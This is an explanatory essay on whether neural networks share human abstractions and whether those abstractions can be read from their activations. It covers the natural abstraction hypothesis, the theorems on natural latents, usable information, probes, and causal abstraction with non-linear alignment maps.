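# Shared abstractions and readable abstractions in neural networks

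## What is the difference between sharing an abstraction and being able to read it?

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is needed for some range of predictions. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of an enormous number of molecules, and it can still be used to predict how the gas will warm a room or push on a piston. People think in abstractions such as "tree", "car" and "promise". Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also form summaries of their training data. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody chooses which summaries the network forms as it trains.

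One question is whether different networks arrive at the same abstractions, and at the ones people use. Another is whether anyone can find a particular abstraction inside a network and read off its value. A yes to the first doesn't imply a yes to the second, because two networks can hold the same abstraction without anyone being able to find it in either. Both questions matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. For example, a person who wants to check what a system represents about consent needs the system to have that concept and needs to know where to look for it.

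### Activations, features and readers

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations. A layer of two neurons computes two numbers, and a layer of a large language model computes thousands. We can treat the list as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that a text is in French. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, so that the activations lie further along the direction the more strongly the property holds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activations h as a weighted sum,

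h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. Usage varies across the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the entries of a learned dictionary of directions, and the components of a circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a causal condition, namely that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

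A basis is the set of directions used as coordinate axes. The neurons form one basis. Any rotation of these axes gives another, in which the same activations have different coordinates but carry the same information.

A reader is a function that computes the value of an abstraction from activations. Some readers use only one neuron. A linear reader takes a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer, and a nonlinear reader may itself be a neural network.

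Convergence is the claim that different learners represent the same abstraction, by a stated standard of sameness. Recoverability is the claim that someone can use a stated class of reader to locate an abstraction in a network's internals and read its value.

### Two networks that differ by a rotation

Consider two small networks that receive sensor data from a spinning gear. Both represent its rotational speed s and its temperature t, each on a scale where zero is a typical value. Network A has two neurons and stores one feature on each, so its activations are (s, t). Network B stores the same two features after a rotation by 45 degrees:

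b₁ = (s − t)/√2 and b₂ = (s + t)/√2.

Three gears give the following activations.

| Gear | Speed | Temperature | Neurons of A | Neurons of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 3, 1 | 1.41, 2.83 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 2, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 1, 3 | −1.41, 2.83 |

The formulas for b₁ and b₂ make B a linear function of A. Solving them for s and t makes A a linear function of B:

s = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and t = (b₂ − b₁)/√2.

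The two networks therefore share both abstractions by any reasonable standard, but neither can be read from a single neuron of B. The first neuron of B has the same value for gears P and Q, and the second has the same value for P and R, although the gears in each pair differ in both speed and temperature. If speed and temperature vary independently and by equal amounts, the best straight-line estimate of speed from either neuron accounts for exactly half of the variance in speed.

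Someone who knows the rotation can recover both values from B's neurons. For gear P, their sum divided by √2 gives the correct speed, 3, and their difference divided by √2 gives the correct temperature, 1. Someone who does not know the rotation but knows the true speeds of P and Q can also recover speed, because those two labelled cases fix the two weights of a linear reader for speed (both are about 0.71). Real layers have thousands of dimensions and some noise, so this takes more labels, but the principle is the same. Someone with neither the rotation nor any labels has only a cloud of points in a plane, and cannot tell which pair of axes is right unless the shape of the cloud provides a clue.

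Shi and colleagues use a rotation of this kind to show that a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features, can result from the choice of coordinates alone. The directions for speed and temperature are still perpendicular in B, so this is not superposition, in which a layer stores features along overlapping directions. Neel Nanda makes the same distinction in his glossary of interpretability terms, quoted in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024), noting that a network may have an interpretable basis other than its neurons. A researcher who inspected B one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that it had no feature for speed.

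### Four combinations

Convergence and recoverability can each hold or fail, so there are four cases. A and B share the gear's speed, and a linear reader with a few labels can recover it from both. If we can read only single neurons, the speed is still shared but can no longer be recovered from B. Neither network has changed, so anyone who claims recoverability has to specify the reader.

*Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Jenner and Chan, 2023) gives a more extreme example of an abstraction that is shared but unreadable. A one-way permutation maps each possible value of a quantity to a distinct value that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose one network stores a quantity X and another stores the permuted version of X. The permutation loses no information, so the mutual information between the two is as high as it can be. But a person who has only the permuted version cannot work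 out X with any realistic amount of computation.

Whether the two networks in the example share X depends on what "same" means. They do if only information counts, but not if translation must also be easy. Lang and colleagues think most people have easy translation in mind when they speak of systems learning the same abstractions. A stricter standard narrows the gap between sharing an abstraction and being able to read it. If two networks are linear functions of each other, someone who knows the map between them and can already read one can read the other too. All three conditions matter; two copies of B agree perfectly, for example, but no one can learn from that agreement which direction stands for speed.

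An abstraction can also be readable in one network without being shared by others. If one image network trains on photographs from Norway and another on photographs from an equatorial island, the Norwegian network may well have a direction for snow that a linear reader can easily find, while the island network has none. Such differences can arise even between networks with much the same training. Lang and colleagues cite early experiments in which several features appeared in one network but not in others.

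In the remaining case, the abstraction is neither shared nor readable. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow for concepts that have no natural human description. A single network might rely on such a unit. Nobody could train a reader on labelled examples of it, because they wouldn't know what to label. Barez and colleagues note that most interpretability research focuses on concepts people readily understand, so it is hard to say how common this case is.

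### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of the expectation that AI systems will share human concepts goes back to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He starts from the idea that people care about trees, cars and other people, not directly about the quantum state of the world. He describes human values as a function of latent variables, which are quantities a mind infers rather than observes directly. If an AI system had the same latent variables, there would be a way to translate between what people care about and what the system represents.

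Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out everything one knew about their exact positions and velocities, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Similarly, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but predicting how the gearbox behaves requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence, in Wentworth's sense, is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. He treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. He considers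 convergence closer to mathematics, something to establish by proving theorems, with experiments to help work out which theorems.

Lang and colleagues found this division too coarse and broke the hypothesis into nine subclaims. One is background: the universe allows good abstractions at all (claim 0). Four make up what they call the universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions:

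- Most systems learn subsets of the same small stock of information (1a). One may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.
- The abstractions in that stock are roughly discrete (1b). Otherwise one system could track speed, another temperature, and others any weighted mixture of the two, with no gaps in between.
- General-purpose systems can learn all of these abstractions (1c), as a person who has never seen snow picks up the concept after a few encounters with it.
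- Humans and machine learning models both belong to this class of systems (1d).

The other four subclaims form the redundant information hypothesis, a proposal about the mathematics. Natural abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system each carry (2a), as every patch of a gear carries evidence of the gear's speed. Formal definitions can capture this redundancy (2b), and the later theory of natural latents is part of the attempt to do so. Most information in the universe is not redundant (2c), because interactions are local and noise and chaos destroy most signals as they travel (2d).

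The claim that people and machines share abstractions depends heavily on abstractions being discrete. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that they are, because one person can learn what another means by a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the possible meanings blended into one another. A commenter objected that cultures and academic fields divide the same subject differently, and proposed separating a "useful" abstraction hypothesis from a stronger "unique" one. Only the unique version would guarantee that people and machines end up with the same concepts.

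However, discrete concepts need not correspond to individual neurons. Each of network B's two neurons holds a weighted mixture of speed and temperature, the kind of quantity that claim 1b rules out as a natural abstraction. B can still represent speed and temperature as separate concepts and use them separately in its later layers. The hypothesis could therefore be true of B even though inspecting its neurons one by one would appear to refute it.

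A more modest claim about convergence, made in 2026, is that learners under similar pressures and in similar environments arrive at similar abstractions, much as sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes. On this view, the agreement may break down when the architecture, the training or the strength of optimisation changes. One doubt about universality raised the same year is that today's networks learn mostly from photographs, text and code that people produced, so their agreement may reflect this common source and may not extend to systems that learn from something else.

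### From shared concepts to findable ones

The nine subclaims are about which information a system keeps, not how a network encodes it. A system can keep the same information in many forms, so the step from "AI systems share our concepts" to "so we can find them" needs an extra premise. As Lang and colleagues understand him, Wentworth takes this step when he argues that universality would help alignment. AI systems would then have "simple internal representations of many human concepts", which should make interpretability more likely to succeed. This argument depends on the representations being simple, which universality alone does not guarantee. When Lang and colleagues give their own views later in the review, they list the lack of any account of encoding as a gap in the theory and illustrate it with the one-way permutation.

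Wentworth claims less in his own 2021 post. He concludes that, if the hypothesis holds, people could specify shared concepts precisely and unambiguously. But specifying a concept identifies a pattern in the world, without showing where a given network stores it. Wentworth treats checking whether a system has learned a particular abstraction as a separate algorithmic problem. To test convergence, he proposes training a system in a simulated environment with known abstractions and then looking for them inside the system. This test requires a method for reading abstractions from the system, so if the search finds nothing, either the abstraction is missing or the method was too weak.

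The extra premise should hold fairly often, because the later layers of a network have to use what the earlier layers compute, and they have limited computation to do it with. An encoding as hard to undo as a one-way permutation would usually be useless to them, so it is unlikely to occur. Other encodings may still be hard to read, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a later layer can use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately.

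Wentworth also expects a theory of abstractions to narrow the search, since researchers would know what kind of mathematical object to look for. Lang and colleagues are less convinced, and reply that interpretability researchers already test what activations mean by following how a network transforms inputs that people understand.

A later essay, *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), sorts the possible reasons for shared concepts into guarantees of translation between world models, the structure of the environment, and the structure of minds. A commenter adds that a translation can exist and still be very hard to carry out, and compares two programs that do the same job, one tidy and the other tangled, with long functions and duplicated code. The commenter expects training to produce something closer to the tangled program unless a system performs better when it can inspect its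 own workings.

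## What do the theorems on natural latents guarantee?

A natural latent is a latent variable that makes parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can infer from any one part alone. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that if one agent uses a natural latent, the value of that latent is a function of the latent variables of any other agent that makes the same predictions and meets one further condition. This gives part of the natural abstraction hypothesis an exact form. The theorem guarantees that the other agent's variables contain this information, but it doesn't limit how much work it takes to extract it.

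### Two agents who make the same predictions

The two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models assign the same probability to every combination of values of two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but they may otherwise differ completely. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the worry that two theories can agree on everything testable and still have quite different internal structures.

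As an example, let X₁ and X₂ be close-up recordings of two patches of the gear from the previous section. Each recording shows how fast the gear is turning and the scratches unique to that patch. The scratches on one patch are independent of those on the other, so the two recordings have only the speed in common.

A latent variable M *mediates* between the observables if they are independent for anyone who knows M:

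P[X₁, X₂ | M] = P[X₁ | M] · P[X₂ | M].

The speed is a mediator, because someone who knows the speed learns nothing more about the second recording by watching the first. The speed together with the scratches on the first patch is also a mediator, and so is the entire first recording. A mediator can include unnecessary information, but it must include everything that connects the two observables.

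A latent variable R is *redundant* if each observable fixes its value without the other:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The gear's speed is redundant, and so is whether it turns faster than ten times a second. The scratches on the first patch are not redundant, because the second recording doesn't show them. A redundant latent can omit some of the information the observables share, but it can't include information found in only one of them.

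A natural latent meets both conditions, as the speed does here. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas, with two well-separated chunks of the gas as the observables. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives practically no information about the other.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

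Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem states that if M mediates between the observables and R is redundant, then R is a function of M. An earlier account of the theory, *Natural Latents: The Math*, compares M to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Anything found at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so it can also be found inside it.

With two observables, the proof is short. For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. R therefore has a single value for each value of M.

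Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem measures the errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(R | X₁) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X₁ would still need in order to specify R. It is zero when X₁ fixes R completely. The error in mediation is the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | M), which is how much one observable still reveals about the other to someone who knows M. The errors add up:

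H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell prove their bound with diagrams, while *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* uses standard inequalities. For someone who knows only M, learning X₁ would remove part of the uncertainty about R and leave at most H(R | X₁), which is one term of the bound. The part removed is at most the information X₁ gives about X₂, given M, plus the uncertainty about R that remains once X₂ is known, and these are the other two terms.

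Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether most of the flips were heads or tails. She then flips it 1,000 more times. The observables are the two batches of flips, the mediator is the bias, and the redundant latent is the median of the first batch.

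| Source of error | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 bits | The flips are independent given the bias |
| Median from the first batch | 0 bits | Carol computes it from these flips |
| Median from the second batch | 0.058 bits | The two medians can differ if the coin is nearly fair |

A rough check gives the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias lies in a window about 0.06 wide around one half. The chance of that is about 6 percent, and in that case the median carries up to 1 bit of information.

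The simple form of the theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it guarantees that someone who knows the bias needs at most about 0.12 bits more to specify the median. Adding the two redundancy errors separately, which the paper leaves as an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits, by a normal approximation. Knowing the median does not come close to determining the bias, because Carol can only infer from it which half of the range the bias is probably in.

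### Guaranteed translation

Suppose that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so that his model accounts for everything that connects them. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the first theorem it is a function of Bob's. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's whether he records the gear's speed in other units, keeps the speed and the scratches together, or stores the whole first recording.

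Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and she wants it to be a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X₁, which trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂. It is therefore redundant, and so natural. Commenters on the post version of *Natural Latents* stressed that this direction requires the guarantee to hold for every possible Bob, and that Alice's latent must be assumed to be a mediator. Without that assumption, she could choose a constant, which is a function of everything but carries no information.

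In general, we can translate only from Bob's latent to Alice's, because Bob's may contain far more information. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

A commenter pointed out that if an AI system's latents mediate between some future observables, and a human concept is redundant across those observables, then the latents determine the value of the concept, even if no person has seen the observables. But the commenter added that people often care about things that are far from determined by what typical sensors record. For example, whether someone gave consent may not be clear from any single recording, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

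The theorems also don't show that learners will form natural latents in the first place. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for that. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow channel can benefit from passing on only the natural latent. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that must handle unreliable inputs can benefit from tracking it. Lang and colleagues observed in 2023 that no theorem derived any form of universality from the pressures on a learner, and the 2025 theorems don't either.

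### How much approximation the guarantee allows

An exact natural latent exists only when the observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines with certainty. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) notes that one percent of noise is enough to break this condition, and *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) notes that generic probability distributions don't meet it. Sometimes there isn't even a good approximate natural latent. If the observables are two single flips of a biased coin, for example, the bias connects them, but one flip is far too little data to identify it.

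Even 1,000 flips do not determine a coin's exact bias. A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, covers such cases. It requires only that each observable give nearly the same information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell prefer the stricter, deterministic definition because its guarantees are cleaner. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. Their August 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gave a proof, but one step turned out to be invalid.

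Lorell's *Redux* (2026) gives a new proof, developed with language models and checked in the proof assistant Lean. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Contributors in the discussion have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2. With a factor of 96, a stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic error below 1 bit, which is as much information as the median carries in the coin example. Lorell would also like a constructive proof, because this one shows that the deterministic latent exists but not how to find it.

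More seriously, the guarantee can fail when Alice and Bob's predictions agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure that the output is random and unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The usual measure of the difference between their predictions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then about 50 bits, since 50 bits of evidence would turn one view into the other. The whole message is a natural latent for Alice, but Bob's natural latent is empty because he sees no relationship to explain. Both latents meet their conditions to within a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

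Some commenters doubted that this was a defect, since a little evidence can rightly change how people think about a system. One short paper may be enough to choose between two theories of the brain. The guarantee still fails, even though this seems right as an account of learning. People and AI systems rarely make exactly the same predictions, and a version of the guarantee that tolerated small differences would cover any subject on which an AI system predicts only slightly better than people do. Constructing the latents by resampling each variable given the others partly repairs the guarantee. In the channel example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. The general bound is weak and gets worse as the number of variables grows.

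### A function that nobody can compute

When the conditions hold, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, or has low entropy given Bob's. A function is any rule that assigns one output to each input, so this one could be as simple as a change of units or take longer than the age of the universe to evaluate.

Lang and colleagues used a one-way permutation π to criticize earlier results, and the same criticism applies to these theorems. Let Alice's natural latent be S, a long string of bits, and let Bob's be π(S), the permuted string. π(S) determines S, so the observables are as independent given Bob's latent as they are given Alice's. Each observable also determines Bob's latent, because one can work out S from it and then apply π. Bob's latent is therefore natural, with no error. As the theorem guarantees, S is a function of π(S), but in practice nobody can evaluate that function.

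This construction has limits. A one-way permutation can hide only a latent with a very large number of possible values. If S were a speed with a hundred distinguishable values, anyone who knew π could try them all. Also, someone who has either observable can compute S from it without Bob's latent. The problem arises for someone who has only Bob's latent, perhaps because Bob has seen something they have not, and unfortunately this is when reading an AI system's latents would be most useful.

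The argument also applies to any other theorem stated only in terms of entropy and mutual information. These quantities stay the same under any one-to-one relabelling of a variable's values, so such a theorem can't distinguish S from π(S). Lang and colleagues mention versions of information theory that count only the information that a reader with limited computation can use. They also point to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, whose version of the universality hypothesis covers the circuits in a network as well as the information.

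The theorems also don't specify where in a network to find a natural latent. Suppose that a network receives X₁ and assigns the correct probabilities to X₂, and that everything it uses for this passes through one layer. The activations of that layer, taken as a whole, are a mediator, so Alice's natural latent is a function of them. But the layer may have thousands of neurons, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the function depends on one of them or all, or whether a linear reader could compute it.

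It doesn't pick out a basis either. If both recordings of the gear also show its temperature, the natural latent is the pair of speed and temperature. The rotated coordinates of network B in the previous section carry the same information, so they are just as natural by this definition. In 2023, Lang and colleagues made the related criticism that the mathematics defined all of the redundant information at once without dividing it into separate abstractions.

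### Has later work closed the gap?

Wentworth fully accepted the point about encoding. He replied in 2023 that he had mainly worked on it for the previous month and expected to continue. The theory has improved since then, but mostly in other respects. For example, Lang and colleagues had objected that the theorems covered infinite limits, while everyday abstractions belong to finite systems. The 2025 theorems include explicit error bounds for finite systems.

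On encoding, the 2025 paper claims only that translation is possible "in principle". Wentworth and Lorell write that the agents still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

Another line of work replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* notes that its proofs still work almost unchanged. Although Kolmogorov complexity is defined in terms of programs, it doesn't count their running time. A short program can recover S from π(S) by trying every possible string, so the one-way permutation passes this version of the test too.

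Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, allows for many latents at once, each attached to the set of observables it influences. This partly divides the shared information into separate concepts. If cameras recorded only the gear's speed and thermometers only its temperature, condensation would keep the two separate. However, it merges latents that influence the same observables, so it would not separate a speed and a temperature that both show up in every recording. According to *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026), the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation. Both theorems conclude that one agent's latents are a function of another's, but neither addresses how much computation that function takes.

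*Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes addressing the problem of location by testing whether activations along some directions in a network meet the two conditions. But in the discussion of the 2025 paper, one of its two coauthors warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models was probably deeply confused.

### Who decides what the parts are?

Lang and colleagues base another objection on the fact that redundancy depends on how one divides the world into variables. They consider two particles on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each particle's position reveals the sign of the other's, so the positions carry redundant information. But one could equally describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance from one particle to the other, and in those coordinates the redundancy can vanish, as an example with four equally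 likely states shows.

| State | Particle 1 | Particle 2 | Centre of mass | Particle 1 minus particle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

If the observables are the two positions, the natural latent is the complete state, which contains 2 bits, because either position determines the other. If the observables are instead the centre of mass and the difference, they are independent, so the natural latent is empty. Apart from a change of scale, switching from the first pair of observables to the second is the same 45-degree rotation that relates networks A and B, applied to the world instead of the neurons.

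To deal with this, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on some way of splitting what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth expects such agreement because physical interactions are local, which gives the world a strongly preferred division into patches of space and time. An agent's senses don't normally deliver a mixture of five distant patches, so the agent has no reason to use such mixtures as its variables. It still has some freedom in how it describes each patch, but this doesn't change what the patches share.

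One of the three critics remained sceptical. It seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. Small local changes of variables can also overlap, so a long series of them can mix variables that are far apart.

Locality is a good answer for cameras and other sensors with fixed positions, because the hardware already divides the input. Even then, the size of the parts matters. Wentworth and Lorell treat 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two batches of 500, because this gives much better error bounds than treating each roll separately. Local patches are harder to define for a system that learns from text, or for a concept such as a promise, where the evidence may be spread over a long conversation and people's later actions.

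## When has an abstraction been read from a network?

A linear reader can recover the gear's speed from network B, but a reader limited to single neurons can't. Mutual information can't express this difference, because it counts everything a reader with unlimited computation could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that depends on the reader.

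### Information that a limited reader can use

The definition starts from a class V of permitted readers. Each reader takes the activations h and assigns a probability to every possible value of the abstraction Y. Its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the true value, so a confident wrong forecast costs a lot. Let H_V(Y | h) be the lowest average penalty that readers in V can reach, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest they can reach while ignoring the activations. Usable information is the difference:

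I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, it can fall almost to zero. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but almost no usable information for anyone who can't decrypt them. The one-way permutation in the previous section is another example.

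If the readers are linear and output a bell curve of fixed width around their estimate, usable information equals the amount of variance in Y that they explain. One neuron of network B therefore gives exactly half as much usable information about the gear's speed as both neurons together.

Usable information also depends on direction. Mutual information between two variables is symmetric, but *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that one variable may be easy to predict from another even when the reverse is hard. Computation can also create usable information. No calculation on h can increase its mutual information with Y, but decrypting a message makes it far more useful to a human reader. Similarly, a layer of a network can make a property available to a linear reader that could not recover it from the layer before. A claim of recoverability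 should therefore specify the layer as well as the reader.

In practice, people estimate usable information from a limited number of labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this estimate. The bound gets looser as the class of readers gets richer, because a rich class can fit chance patterns in the sample. But a very simple class may contain no function that predicts Y from h.

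### What a probe's score can and cannot establish

A probe is a reader that researchers train on labelled examples of a property they named in advance. Most probes are linear, and a low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that the property is absent. Shi and colleagues describe a neuron that stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as the difference f₁ − f₂. The best linear reader explains half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A simple nonlinear reader treats a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second, and it errs only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, this reader explains about 99 percent of the variance.

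A flexible probe may score high because it has memorized its examples. Even if it hasn't, a high score doesn't show whether the network uses the property, and the probe's weights don't necessarily show where the network stores it. Suppose that a network stores speed s along the direction (1, 0) and temperature t along (1, 1), so that its activations are (s + t, t). The correct linear reader for speed subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's. Its weights are (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the direction that stores speed, because the reader also has to cancel the temperature.

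### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. We can illustrate each level with the same concept, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A language model needs this distinction to continue "The keys next to the counter" with "are" rather than "is".

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed for grammatical number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about it | Some reader predicts singular or plural better than a forecast made without the activations |
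| 2. Accessibility | A stated class of reader recovers its value to a stated accuracy | For example, a linear reader explains at least 95 percent of the variance |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature's own direction from the activations, up to order, sign and scale | The method finds the direction, and there are grounds for ruling out other directions that fit the data equally well |
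| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model completes sentences as before when researchers replace its activations with a reconstruction built from features |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Switching the feature from plural to singular turns "are" into "is", and does so through the pathway that the researchers proposed |
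| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts interventions that nobody used in building it | Researchers forecast what will happen when they alter another part of the pathway, and the forecast comes true |

Shi and colleagues stress that the levels don't form a strict order. Researchers may read number very accurately even when several sets of directions fit the activations equally well, so there is accessibility without identification. A reconstruction may preserve every completion and still work differently inside. Most of the disputes below concern the fifth level, where researchers intervene on a network and infer from the result that they have found one of its variables.

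### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a framework for checking whether a network works like a simpler algorithm. Suppose a language model adds 38 and 25, and a researcher suspects it uses the school method of adding the ones digits, carrying a one if they sum to more than 9, and then adding the tens digits. The carry is an intermediate variable of this algorithm, and here it equals 1. The researcher runs the model on 21 + 14, where the carry is 0, copies the part of the activations thought to hold the carry, and pastes it into the run on 38 + 25. If that part does hold the carry, the model should now answer 53 instead of 63. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

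Researchers can swap more than groups of neurons. They use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, then swap some of these coordinates and convert back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the swaps succeed. The alignment map has the same role as a reader but must also be able to write values. Researchers normally allow only rotations because they assume that networks store variables along directions.

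Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an alignment map that makes every swap succeed, as long as the swapped values come from running real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
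- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output follows from at least one setting of the activations, with no ties.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability one when their weights are random and rounding is ignored.

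The proof shows why the result reveals so little about the network. No two inputs produce the same activations at a layer, so each layer's activations determine the input and therefore the value of every variable in every algorithm for the task. A sufficiently intricate map can encode all of this in each coordinate. A swap then produces a combination of coordinates that may never occur in normal operation, and the map's inverse has to convert it into some setting of the activations. Sutter and colleagues choose a setting that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. They can always find an unused one, because uncountably many settings lead to each answer and only countably many combinations need one. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, and the network's later layers only convert the chosen activations into the answer.

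### Alignment with networks that have learned nothing

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could train one, so Sutter and colleagues tried training maps of increasing complexity, including on networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained networks, because they don't solve the task.

In the first task, a network receives four short vectors and decides whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The candidate algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them. In a trained three-layer network, rotations were accurate in the earlier layers but much less accurate in the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the two equalities. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. On an untrained network, the most complex map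 still reached more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

The second task used Pythia, a family of small language models. The model reads a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm's variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even with full training. The largest learns it from about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, including at step zero. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

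Trained maps can't fit everything. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model probably depended on names the map had already seen.

The other result is for an algorithm that does the first task by copying the first vector and making all the comparisons at the end. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The non-linear map fitted more than 99 percent of its training examples when there were only 1,000, but it never got above 55 percent when there were 1.28 million. The perfect map was evidently too complicated for a network of that size to learn.

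### Too weak or too strong

Making a reader more complex can help it find abstractions that a simpler one would miss, but it can also lead the reader to produce abstractions that the network lacks. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide when to stop adding complexity.

Researchers who worked on probes faced the same problem earlier and never settled it. Some measured how well a probe could memorize and corrected for it. Others reported a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, or measured the length of the description needed for both the probe and its errors. These methods all show the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but researchers still have to decide how much complexity is acceptable.

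One response is to keep to linear maps unless there is evidence against them. Researchers disagree about how much this would miss. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) replied to similar doubts by saying that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, researchers had mostly searched with linear methods, so the lack of such findings is weak evidence that these variables are rare.

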